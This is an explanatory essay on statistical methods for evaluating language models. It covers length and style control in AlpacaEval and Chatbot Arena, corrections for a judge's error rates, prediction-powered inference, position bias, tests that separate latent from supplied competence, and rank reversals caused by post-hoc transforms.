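AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, reply to each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's reply is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

The judge favours long replies. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary replies rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

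To remove this effect, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δℓ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The first term is the difference in quality between model m and baseline b. The second term contains Δℓ, the difference in length between the two replies; s, the standard deviation of that difference; and φ, the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference counts little more than a large one. The third term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. For example, if quality contributes −0.4 to the log-odds for one instruction and length contributes +0.6, the regression gives the model a 55% chance of winning at the actual lengths and 40% at equal length.

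Length control raised the baseline's score for concise replies from 22.9% to 41.9% and lowered its score for detailed replies from 64.3% to 51.6%. It also reversed some rankings. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel, whose replies were nearly twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's, scored 34.9% to Claude's 29.0% before the correction and 30.0% to Claude's 40.4% after it. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous replies, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be chance.

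A length-controlled win rate is a prediction about replies the model never wrote, so it can be high even when the actual replies are poor. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's replies down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and raised it to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Ordinary instructions about length can also change the result. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its replies.

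### Style control in arena rankings

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies the same idea to Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS then ran. The site ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference. Style control adds terms for the style of the two replies:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + Σⱼ γⱼzⱼ )

Each z compares the two replies on one feature, either length or the number of headers, lists or bold phrases. LMSYS divided the difference between the two values by their sum, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. It then normalised the results to make the coefficients γ comparable. The coefficient was 0.249 for length and 0.031 or less for the other three features. Between equally strong models, one normalised unit of extra length therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

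The ranking uses only the β values, which changed considerably when the style terms were added. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The voters in the Arena are people, so there is no separate human standard by which to judge their verdicts wrong. Style control estimates which reply people would prefer if the two were similar in length and layout, rather than which they prefer as written.

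The votes that Dubois and colleagues used as their standard for AlpacaEval also favoured longer replies, so a judge that matched the voters perfectly would keep some preference for length. Removing all of the judge's preference for length still seems to have improved its agreement with the voters, probably because its preference was much stronger than theirs.

### When length is part of quality

A longer reply may be better because it includes a step the reader needs. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together, for example when a model explains its reasoning on a hard question. If better models tend to explain more, the regression can attribute part of their quality to length, and the correction then removes that part from their scores.

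An evaluator could separate the two by padding a reply with repetition and checking whether the judge's preference for it grows. If it does, the judge is biased, since the padding helps nobody. If the evaluator deletes a necessary step and the reply loses, the judge is right. AlpacaEval's prompts for concise and detailed answers change content along with length, so the swing from 22.9% to 64.3% mixes both effects. LMSYS named randomised trials of this kind as future work.

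What counts as style also depends on the task. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone, and this adjustment moved Grok-3 down and Claude 3.7 up. In the same data, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users jokingly ask for insults. A harsh tone is part of a good answer to "Roast me". According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the uncontrolled ranking by default in August 2025, after Arena found that style affects votes differently in search.

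Correcting for length also doesn't ensure that a judge's remaining preferences reflect substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of language-model judges and more concrete measures of alignment.

### Correcting for known error rates

When a judge gives yes/no verdicts, its error rates are enough to correct the total. Suppose it flags harmful replies. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. If the true rate of harmful replies is r, the flagged rate f combines correct flags with false alarms:

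f = r · Se + (1 − r)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in r gives f = r(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for r gives

r = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm.

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.75. The correction changes a flagged rate of 12% to (0.12 − 0.05)/0.75 = 9.3%. For this judge, the raw rate overstates harm when the true rate is below 20%. Above 20%, it understates harm because missed cases outnumber false alarms.

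A flagged rate of 4% becomes −1.3%, which is impossible. This judge should flag 5% of replies even from a system that is never harmful, so a rate of 4% means either that chance lowered the count or that the specificity is higher on this system than 0.95. Reporting the result as 0% would hide that uncertainty. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

Var(r) ≈ [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

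Here n is the number of replies the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people have labelled to measure the judge's errors. With 1,000 graded replies and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from about 3% to 15%. The estimate of −1.3% is impossible as a rate, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) refines this interval for small samples and tests the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the average bias in the win rates of all six models to nearly zero. The intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

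A corrected judge is worth using only if it gives a more precise estimate than people would get by spending the same labelling effort grading the system's replies directly. In the 9.3% example, direct grading of 200 replies would have a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.0 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both to beat direct grading even when the true rate is 50%, where a judge helps most. At 95% on both, it helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, so for rare harms people should often grade the replies themselves. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat direct grading, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

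### One correction for several systems

Labels that measure a judge's errors can be worth collecting if the evaluator reuses them for every system being graded. Reusing them works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system.

Suppose two chatbots both give harmful replies 5% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 on each. Its specificity is 0.95 on chatbot A but 0.90 on chatbot B, because B explains its refusals at length and the judge misclassifies some of the explanations as harmful advice. The judge flags 8.75% of A's replies and 13.5% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 5% for A and 11.3% for B, so B wrongly appears more than twice as harmful as A.

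A shared correction cannot fix a wrong ranking. It subtracts the same number from every flagged rate and divides by the same J, so when J is positive, it keeps the order and widens the gaps. If the judge's bias has put the wrong system ahead, the correction increases that system's lead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a judge's mistake worse. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which have an answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, acting as the judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's replies but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and the shared correction in effect divided 12.7 by 0.38, which gives about 33. Measuring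 the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the new interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead, because dividing by a J near zero magnifies every error.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A large difference rules out using a shared correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the two models were 0.3 points apart, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, a gap that tested as statistically significant.

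### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator has the judge grade a large number of replies and people grade a small random sample from the same system. The judge grades that sample too. The estimate is

(judge's average on the large set) + (human average − judge's average on the small sample)

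Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 replies. On a separate sample of 200, it passes 72% and people pass 62%. The judge's pass rate is 10 points too high on the sample, so we subtract 10 points from 70% and estimate 60%. This subtraction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever errors it makes, provided that the sample is representative.

The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the human graders agree. If they disagree on 28 of the 200 replies, the standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the 200 human labels alone. Without a judge, the same precision would take about 350 human labels. The saving can be substantial for dangerous content, where the graders may have to be domain experts.

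A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

(human average) + λ · (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The evaluator picks the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. In the example, λ = 0.76 and the estimate is 60.5%. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels. The error-rate correction divides by J, so it has no such protection.

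In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure. The 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly missed the true lead. On the mathematics questions, the estimate was off by about a point.

Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because prediction-powered inference can fail when the human labels come from an older batch. If 75% of the old replies were good and only 50% of the new ones are, the judge's average error changes even if its sensitivity and specificity do not. Fiedler found that sensitivity and specificity can also change when the tested model changes. Labelling a fresh random sample from each system avoids both problems, but each added system requires more human labels.

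A judge's verdicts can add only limited information to human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences with about 55,000 human votes from the Arena and found agreement on 68.34%. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, even unlimited verdicts from such a judge are worth only about 15% more human labels. The paper's remedy is to train a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and use the judge's labels there. Most versions of the method also assume that the evaluator chooses comparisons without looking at earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which models to compare next.

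### Position bias

A judge that compares two replies may favour the one it reads first, or the one labelled "A". Unlike length, position has nothing to do with quality, so correcting for it doesn't penalise good replies. People have this bias too. In May 2026, Arena found that voters in one kind of comparison favoured the model on the left, and added a term to its regression to account for this.

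The usual remedy for an automated judge's position bias is order-swapping, in which the evaluator runs each comparison twice with the replies in opposite orders. Suppose the judge picks model X in both orders on 50 of 100 prompts, picks model Y in both on 20, and changes its choice on the other 30. Counting the 30 as ties gives X a win rate of 65%, while dropping them gives 71%. Dropping them exaggerates X's lead if the judge tends to change its choice when the replies are close in quality. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) point out in *CalibraEval* that both treatments can discard information, since the judge may have favored X strongly in one order and Y only slightly in the other.

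CalibraEval instead adjusts the judge's probabilities, without using human labels. Let s₀ be the probability of "A" in the original layout. Let s₁ be the probability of "A" when the two labelled replies appear in reverse order but keep their letters, and s₂ the probability when A is the label of the other reply. The method looks for a function g that minimises the sum, over many comparisons, of

[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

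The first term is smallest when the judge's preference stays with the same reply after its letter changes, and the second is smallest when the order of the replies on the page doesn't affect that preference. Without the third term, the function could minimize both by always returning 50%. CalibraEval also requires that g never decrease, so g can affect the final choice only by moving the threshold for choosing "A", much like the corrections for answer preference in multiple-choice tests.

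Li and colleagues measured agreement between verdicts across the rearranged layouts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. CalibraEval raised the average from 31.1 to 39.2 for Llama-3-8B, but only from 78.1 to 78.5 for GPT-4o, which had less bias to remove.

A later comparison was less favourable. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested CalibraEval and PriDe, which divides out a prior for each letter, against its own method, which trains the judge to choose the same reply in either order. The table shows how often, as a percentage of comparisons, each judge chose the same reply in both orders on MT-Bench, a set of replies with human preferences.

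| Judge | Uncorrected | PriDe | CalibraEval | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 46.2 | 42.1 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 | 91.6 |

CalibraEval made the strongest judge less consistent and barely changed the judge's agreement with human preferences, from 78.5% to 78.8%. PriDe made the same judge more consistent but lowered its agreement to 77.2%. Retraining did best on both measures, with 81.4% agreement, but this result comes from the method's developers. Retraining also requires access to the judge's weights.

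Simply swapping the order of the replies works fairly well for Qwen3-32B. When the model chose the same reply in both orders, it agreed with the human preference about 84% of the time. When it changed its choice, exactly one of the two verdicts had to be right, so those comparisons give no usable verdict. But consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always picked the longer reply would be perfectly consistent.

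## Tests for whether a transform reveals or adds competence

RBCorr raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on reading comprehension from 59% to 88% by shifting a threshold. In another experiment, telling three models how many options in each question were correct raised their share of fully correct answers from 33% to 54%. The first gain looks like latent competence, an ability the system has but its raw output doesn't show. The second is at least partly manufactured competence, a gain that comes from information or computation the evaluator supplies. Both raise the score, so an evaluator needs other ways to tell them apart.

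### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker says on a given occasion, including slips and lapses of memory. In 2020, Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of humans and machines. According to the summary in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), he argued that a gap in scores may come from differences in how people and machines take the test.

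Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without assuming that a model knows anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models usually guard only against the first kind of error, crediting a model with competence it lacks.

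An auxiliary factor masks competence by making performance worse, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability under test. A preference for answering "yes" on a reading test meets both conditions. Researchers disagree about whether some other factors are separate. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly without a programming tool. The failure was auxiliary if counting is separate from analogy, but it showed a lack of the tested ability if analogy means applying a rule in an unfamiliar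 order, and no experiment can settle which definition to use.

The phrase "ideal conditions" also needs a limit, because any model would pass under conditions that included the answer. Philosophers often say that a person has an ability if she would succeed when she tried. A model need not literally try, but an evaluator can check whether its answers respond to the task. If the planet question asks for the longest day instead of the shortest, the answer should change from Jupiter to Venus. If the question is only reworded to begin "Name the planet with", the answer should stay the same. A model has the ability if, under some conditions, its answers respond to the task in this way and are reliably correct. Lucky guesses and answers copied from the prompt fail this test.

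Llama-3.1-8B's raw answers on the reading test barely responded to the questions, but its log-odds did, which is why moving the threshold helped.

### What a transform can add to an output

Information theory puts a limit on what a transform can do. Let Y be the correct answer and O the model's output. The mutual information between them is the amount by which the output reduces uncertainty about the answer:

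I(Y; O) = H(Y) − H(Y | O)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before anyone reads the output, and H(Y | O) is what remains afterwards. With four equally likely options, H(Y) is 2 bits. If a transform g takes the output as its only input, and nobody used the answers to these questions to design it, then

I(Y; g(O)) ≤ I(Y; O)

This is the data-processing inequality. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) connects it with the adage "garbage in, garbage out". If a model answers C to every question, its answers carry no information about the correct ones, and no relabelling of them will beat 25% on a balanced four-option test.

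A transform can still raise the score, because accuracy may not reflect all the information in the output. Suppose a model always names the letter after the correct one, and names A when the answer is D. It scores 0%, but its answers carry the full 2 bits per question, and moving each one back a letter gives 100%. The evaluator chose this relabelling from the 24 possible for four letters, which adds at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, for the whole test. The answers to 100 questions contain 200 bits, so at least 195 came from the model.

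The same accounting supports RBCorr. On 1,000 yes/no questions, at most 1,001 threshold positions give different results, so even an evaluator who chose the position using the whole answer key would supply only about 10 bits. An accuracy of 88% on 1,000 balanced questions requires about 470 bits.

An evaluator adds outside information most openly by fitting a transform to labelled answers, as when Platt scaling fits two numbers. Trying several transforms and keeping the one with the best score also adds information, even if none of them has a fitted number. The transform itself can also contain information. A language model used to extract answers may contain knowledge of the subject, and adjusting a model to say "yes" 10% of the time uses knowledge of the test. The amount of information matters most when the evaluator supplies something new for each question, such as the number of correct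 options, because the total then grows with the length of the test.

### Computation without new information

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question with "17 × 24", and the evaluator's software computes 408. The reply determined the answer, so the software added no information in the technical sense, but it did the multiplication. In an extreme case, a model only repeats the question and the transform is a program that solves it. The repeated question determines the answer, so the data-processing inequality holds even though the model contributed nothing.

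Pimentel and colleagues proved a similar result about BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT turns each sentence into lists of numbers, and different sentences practically never get the same lists. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the numbers, so the numbers contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Mutual information alone therefore cannot show that BERT's processing is useful.

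*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces mutual information with the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. In its example, an intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in code. The message is useless to a reader who cannot break the code, so decoding it creates usable information. Because processing can add usable information, the data-processing inequality does not hold under this definition. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a good representation makes information more usable without creating new information.

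An evaluator therefore has to consider how much computation the transform performs as well as what information it contains. Dividing by a temperature is too simple to solve a mathematics problem. A second language model might solve it, which the evaluator can check by giving that model the question without the first model's reply.

### Counting any success

In best-of-k scoring, the evaluator runs the system k times on each question and counts the question as right if any attempt is right. This is the extreme case of selecting with labels, because the evaluator uses the key to pick the winning attempt on every question. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the score is

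1 − (1 − p)^k

A random guesser on four-option questions has p = 0.25, so it scores 76% at k = 5 and 94% at k = 10. Choosing one of five attempts can supply up to log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, per question. The answer contains only 2 bits, so the evaluator can supply all the information in the final score.

In majority voting, the evaluator also runs the system k times but takes the most common answer, breaking ties at random. This doesn't require the answer key. The table compares the two methods for the guesser and for a model that is right on 40% of attempts and spreads the rest evenly over the three wrong options.

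| System | One attempt | Majority of five | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 25% | 25% | 76% |
| Right on 40% of attempts | 40% | 51% | 92% |

Voting does not raise the guesser's score. It helps the second model because the right answer is its most frequent one, which is a property of the model. On questions where a wrong answer is the most frequent, voting lowers the score. Voting also takes five times the computation, so the 51% describes a product only if the product runs the model five times and votes.

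Best-of-k is a reasonable measure when someone without the answer key can recognise a success. A programmer, for example, can run five candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Best-of-k also makes sense for repeated jailbreak attempts, where one success is enough to cause harm.

Researchers sometimes define human competence in a similar way. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and uses it to draw a new one. It says average scores measure how well paid internet workers do at a given rate of pay, while competence is whether any human could solve the puzzle in principle. This definition of competence amounts to best-of-k, with each person counted as one attempt. It works for these puzzles because nobody is likely to draw the right grid by luck, but on a question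 with four options, a large group guessing at random would probably include someone who was right, and the question would count as within human competence.

### Right under some phrasing or under every phrasing

Evaluators can also collect several attempts by rewording a question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions from four benchmarks, removed rewordings that changed the meaning, and tested 13 models on the rest. They call the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording its maximum capability, and the share it gets right under every wording its reliable capability. In some cases, maximum capability was about 30 points higher than accuracy on the original wording. They interpret this difference as knowledge the model has but does not consistently retrieve.

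They defend this reading on the grounds that the models wrote free text, where a correct guess is very unlikely. A model that names Paris as the capital of France probably didn't pick it at random from thousands of cities. The defence is weaker for questions with few plausible answers, such as the decade of an event, and it fails for multiple choice. A later paper, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to six benchmarks, including MMLU, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. A model that made a new random guess for each of seven wordings of a four-option question would get at least one right 87% of the time.

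Models can also be right under every wording of a question without any knowledge of the subject. On a balanced four-option test, a model that always answers C is right under every wording of a quarter of the questions. A model that guesses at random each time is almost never right under every wording, so it looks less reliable. It still looks more capable than the first model because it is right under at least one wording of more questions, though neither has any knowledge of the subject.

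Errors in the test also accumulate across rewordings. If a judge passes 2% of wrong answers, a model that answers eight rewordings wrongly has about a 15% chance of getting at least one "success". If 3% of rewordings change the question, 22% of sets of eight contain at least one that does, and a model that answers the changed question correctly can fail the "every wording" standard. Adding wordings can only raise the "at least one success" score and lower the "every wording" score, so the wordings have to be the same for every model.

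The later paper avoids relying on either extreme by estimating a question's accessibility, A, the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen wording. Averages over the questions then give the chance that at least one of k wordings succeeds and the chance that all of them do:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Suppose one model is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, while another is right on 60% of the wordings of every question. Both average 60%. The first scores 60% on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, while the second scores 99% on Access@5 and 8% on Reliable@5.

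Real models differ in this way too, though less sharply. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, Reliable@5 and Access@5 ranked 53% in opposite orders. The largest disagreement was on MMLU, where Llama-3-8B was 10.0 points ahead of Llama-3.1-8B on Reliable@5 but 9.3 points behind on Access@5. Since MMLU is multiple choice, part of that difference could come from Llama-3-8B guessing more consistently.

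Randomness in sampling does not explain the effect of wording. Faghih and colleagues measured how often two answers disagreed when the wording stayed the same and when it changed, using the same sampling settings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers disagreed more often when the wording changed. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, answers disagreed 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings.

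The remaining question is which of the two measures captures latent competence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition than "right at least once". It defines a capability as present when average performance is significantly above a baseline and remains so after small changes of wording, and as latent when prompting or steering can bring it out without further training. By this definition, one success in eight is weak evidence on a multiple-choice question and moderate evidence in free text. Success under all eight is more than the definition requires, since a person who misreads one of eight versions of a question has not lost the ability to answer it.

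A practical version of this standard would measure how much of the hidden success someone could find without the key. Faghih and colleagues' results on GSM8K suggest that it may not be much. Majority voting over the wordings beat the average wording by 2.0 to 5.1 points for all 13 models. But it beat the original wording only for GPT-3.5, so voting mostly recovered accuracy that rewording had lost.

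In another test, seven models reworded short factual questions themselves before answering them, and six gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. More willingness to guess would explain the rise in correct answers just as well as better retrieval would.

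### Null systems and control tasks

Interpretability researchers faced the same problem earlier with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a language model's internal activations. A probe may be highly accurate because the model encodes the property, or because the probe learned the task from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always be tag 7 and "ran" always tag 31, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. No language model could have learned them from text, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

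| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was much better at memorising random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and removed much of its ability to memorise. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's first and second layers. The first gave slightly better accuracy, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second gave higher selectivity, at 31.4 against 26.0.

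Pimentel and colleagues object that limiting the probe makes no sense, because a stronger probe gives a better estimate of the information present. They add that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word, so they are easier to learn from a representation that identifies words clearly. A high control score therefore does not prove that the probe did the real task alone. But Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between reading and learning. They also found that Hewitt and Liang's control and Pimentel and colleagues' alternative led to much the same choice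 of probe. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy.

An evaluator can run the equivalent control on a transform by applying it to a null system, whose outputs have no connection to the correct answers. The simplest null system returns blank replies, which exposed graders that pass an empty answer. Shuffling the model's outputs among the questions is often a better control because it keeps the model's style and answer preferences but breaks the link between each output and its question. If the transform also reads the question, the questions have to stay in place while the outputs move.

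Shuffling the answers detects gains that come from knowing the proportion of each answer. In the earlier example, where 10% of the statements were true, making the model say "yes" 10% of the time added 8 points to its accuracy. With shuffled answers, the same change adds 10 points, from 72% to 82%, so the gain isn't evidence of hidden ability. RBCorr passes this control because accuracy on a balanced yes/no test with shuffled answers is 50% at any threshold.

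### Picking the best of several rules

If an evaluator tries ten extraction rules on the test and reports the score of the best one, some of that rule's lead will be luck. If all ten have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, the highest score will average about 77% on a 100-question test and about 72% on a 1,000-question test.

Real rules agree on most replies, so the inflation is usually smaller. For m rules and N independent questions, a standard bound holds however much the rules overlap:

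average inflation ≤ √(ln m / 2N)

For Verma's three extraction rules and 1,319 problems, the bound is 2.0 points, so luck in choosing the best rule cannot explain the 36-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. Such luck would be a serious concern if the gap were one or two points, or if the evaluator had tried more combinations. For example, four extractors, three corrections and five prompts make 60 combinations, for which the bound on 100 questions is 14 points.

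Best-of-k scoring allows a different choice on each of N questions, which amounts to selecting from k^N rules. For k = 5, the bound is then 90 points, and a longer test does not lower it.

An evaluator can remove the inflation by choosing the rule on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. This also works for fitted numbers, as long as nobody changes the transform after seeing the second score. Using separate sets doesn't remove the effect of knowledge inside the transform. If the transform is a language model that can answer the questions itself, it will do so just as well on a fresh set.

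### Applying the tests to three transforms

Five checks follow from these arguments. The evaluator can run the transform on a null system, fit and select it only on held-out labels, use few fitted parameters, try the fitted transform in a new setting, and ask whether users could apply it themselves. The table applies these checks to three cases from earlier sections: Platt scaling of Claude Opus 5 on the biology benchmark EDB-Bio, RBCorr on Llama-3.1-8B's reading answers, and a second call in which Qwen3-8B reads R1-Llama-8B's replies to MMLU questions.

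| Check | Platt scaling | RBCorr | Second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | Brier score falls from 0.277 to 0.200 | Accuracy rises from 59% to 88% | 72.5%, against 64.8% under the best fixed rule |
| Null system | Falls from 0.49 to 0.25 | Stays at 50% | About 72% from the question alone |
| Labels | Each half of the test scored with the other half's fit | A separate balanced set | None |
| Fitted numbers | Two per area of biology | One | None, but the reader has about 8 billion parameters |
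| New setting | Untested, and sensitive to the base rate | Usually fails | Needs no refitting |
| Users | Those with labelled results from the same field | Developers with one fixed type of question | Anyone who can run a second model |

The null system for Platt scaling is a forecaster that says 99% or 1% at random. On a test where half the hypotheses are true, its Brier score is 0.49, and Platt scaling brings it to 0.25 by moving every forecast to about 50%. Its forecasts contain no information, yet its score improves by 0.24, three times as much as Claude Opus 5's. The size of an improvement from recalibration therefore doesn't measure hidden ability. The evidence for Claude's ability is that its recalibrated score, 0.200, is better than the null system's 0.25.

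RBCorr does well on the first three checks but badly on transfer. The first three checks concern where the information came from, while transfer concerns where the fitted threshold still works, so a failed transfer is not evidence that the evaluator supplied the ability.

The second call shows the reverse pattern. It passes three of the checks because it uses no labels, has nothing to fit and is available to any user. It fails only the null check, since Qwen3-8B does about as well with no reply to read. This doesn't show that Qwen3-8B ignored the replies. Fixed rules had already found correct answers in 64.8% of them, which leaves about eight points in doubt. The same method passes the null check when the reader is as weak as Gemma-3-1B.

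We can't tell from the question about users whether a transform adds competence. Anyone can pair R1-Llama-8B with Qwen3-8B and get 72.5%, but that score measures the two models together.

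## How transforms change the ranking of models

A transform that adds five points to every model's score doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants to know which model is best. But many transforms help some models far more than others, which can change the ranking. This happened with the invented models A and B after recalibration and with real chatbots after length control.

### A definition of rank reversal

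Let L(X) be the loss of system X on a test, where lower is better, and let T(X) be the system after a transform. A rank reversal occurs when

L(A) > L(B) but L(T(A)) < L(T(B))

If the gain from the transform is G(X) = L(X) − L(T(X)), this happens exactly when

G(A) − G(B) > L(A) − L(B) > 0

A transform reverses the ranking of two models, A and B, if A starts behind B and its gain exceeds B's by more than the original gap. Whether this is possible depends on the measure as well as the transform. Temperature scaling, for example, can reorder models by log loss but not by accuracy.

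*Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader definition that covers transforms which combine several models. It compares two groups of equal size, with each model in the first paired with one in the second. A reversal occurs if no model in the first group is better than its partner, yet the first group gives the better result once each group's models are combined.

### Reversals between versions of the same model

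Ranjan and colleagues studied temperature scaling together with ensembling, which averages several networks' outputs, and weight averaging. Weight averaging averages copies of a network's parameters saved after each pass through the training data (an epoch) in a single training run. Developers usually pick the epoch with the best raw score and then apply transforms like these. This selects the best final model only if that epoch also scores best after the transforms.

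The first experiments used small photographs sorted into ten classes, with several sets of human labels of varying quality. In the worst set, about 40% of the labels were wrong. Choosing by raw score gave networks from around epoch 10, whose average error fell from 46.8% to 44.3% after all three transforms. Networks from epoch 24 had a higher raw error, 49.7%, but the transforms reduced it to 42.9%. The test labels were just as unreliable, so even a network that recognised every object would have had an error of about 40%.

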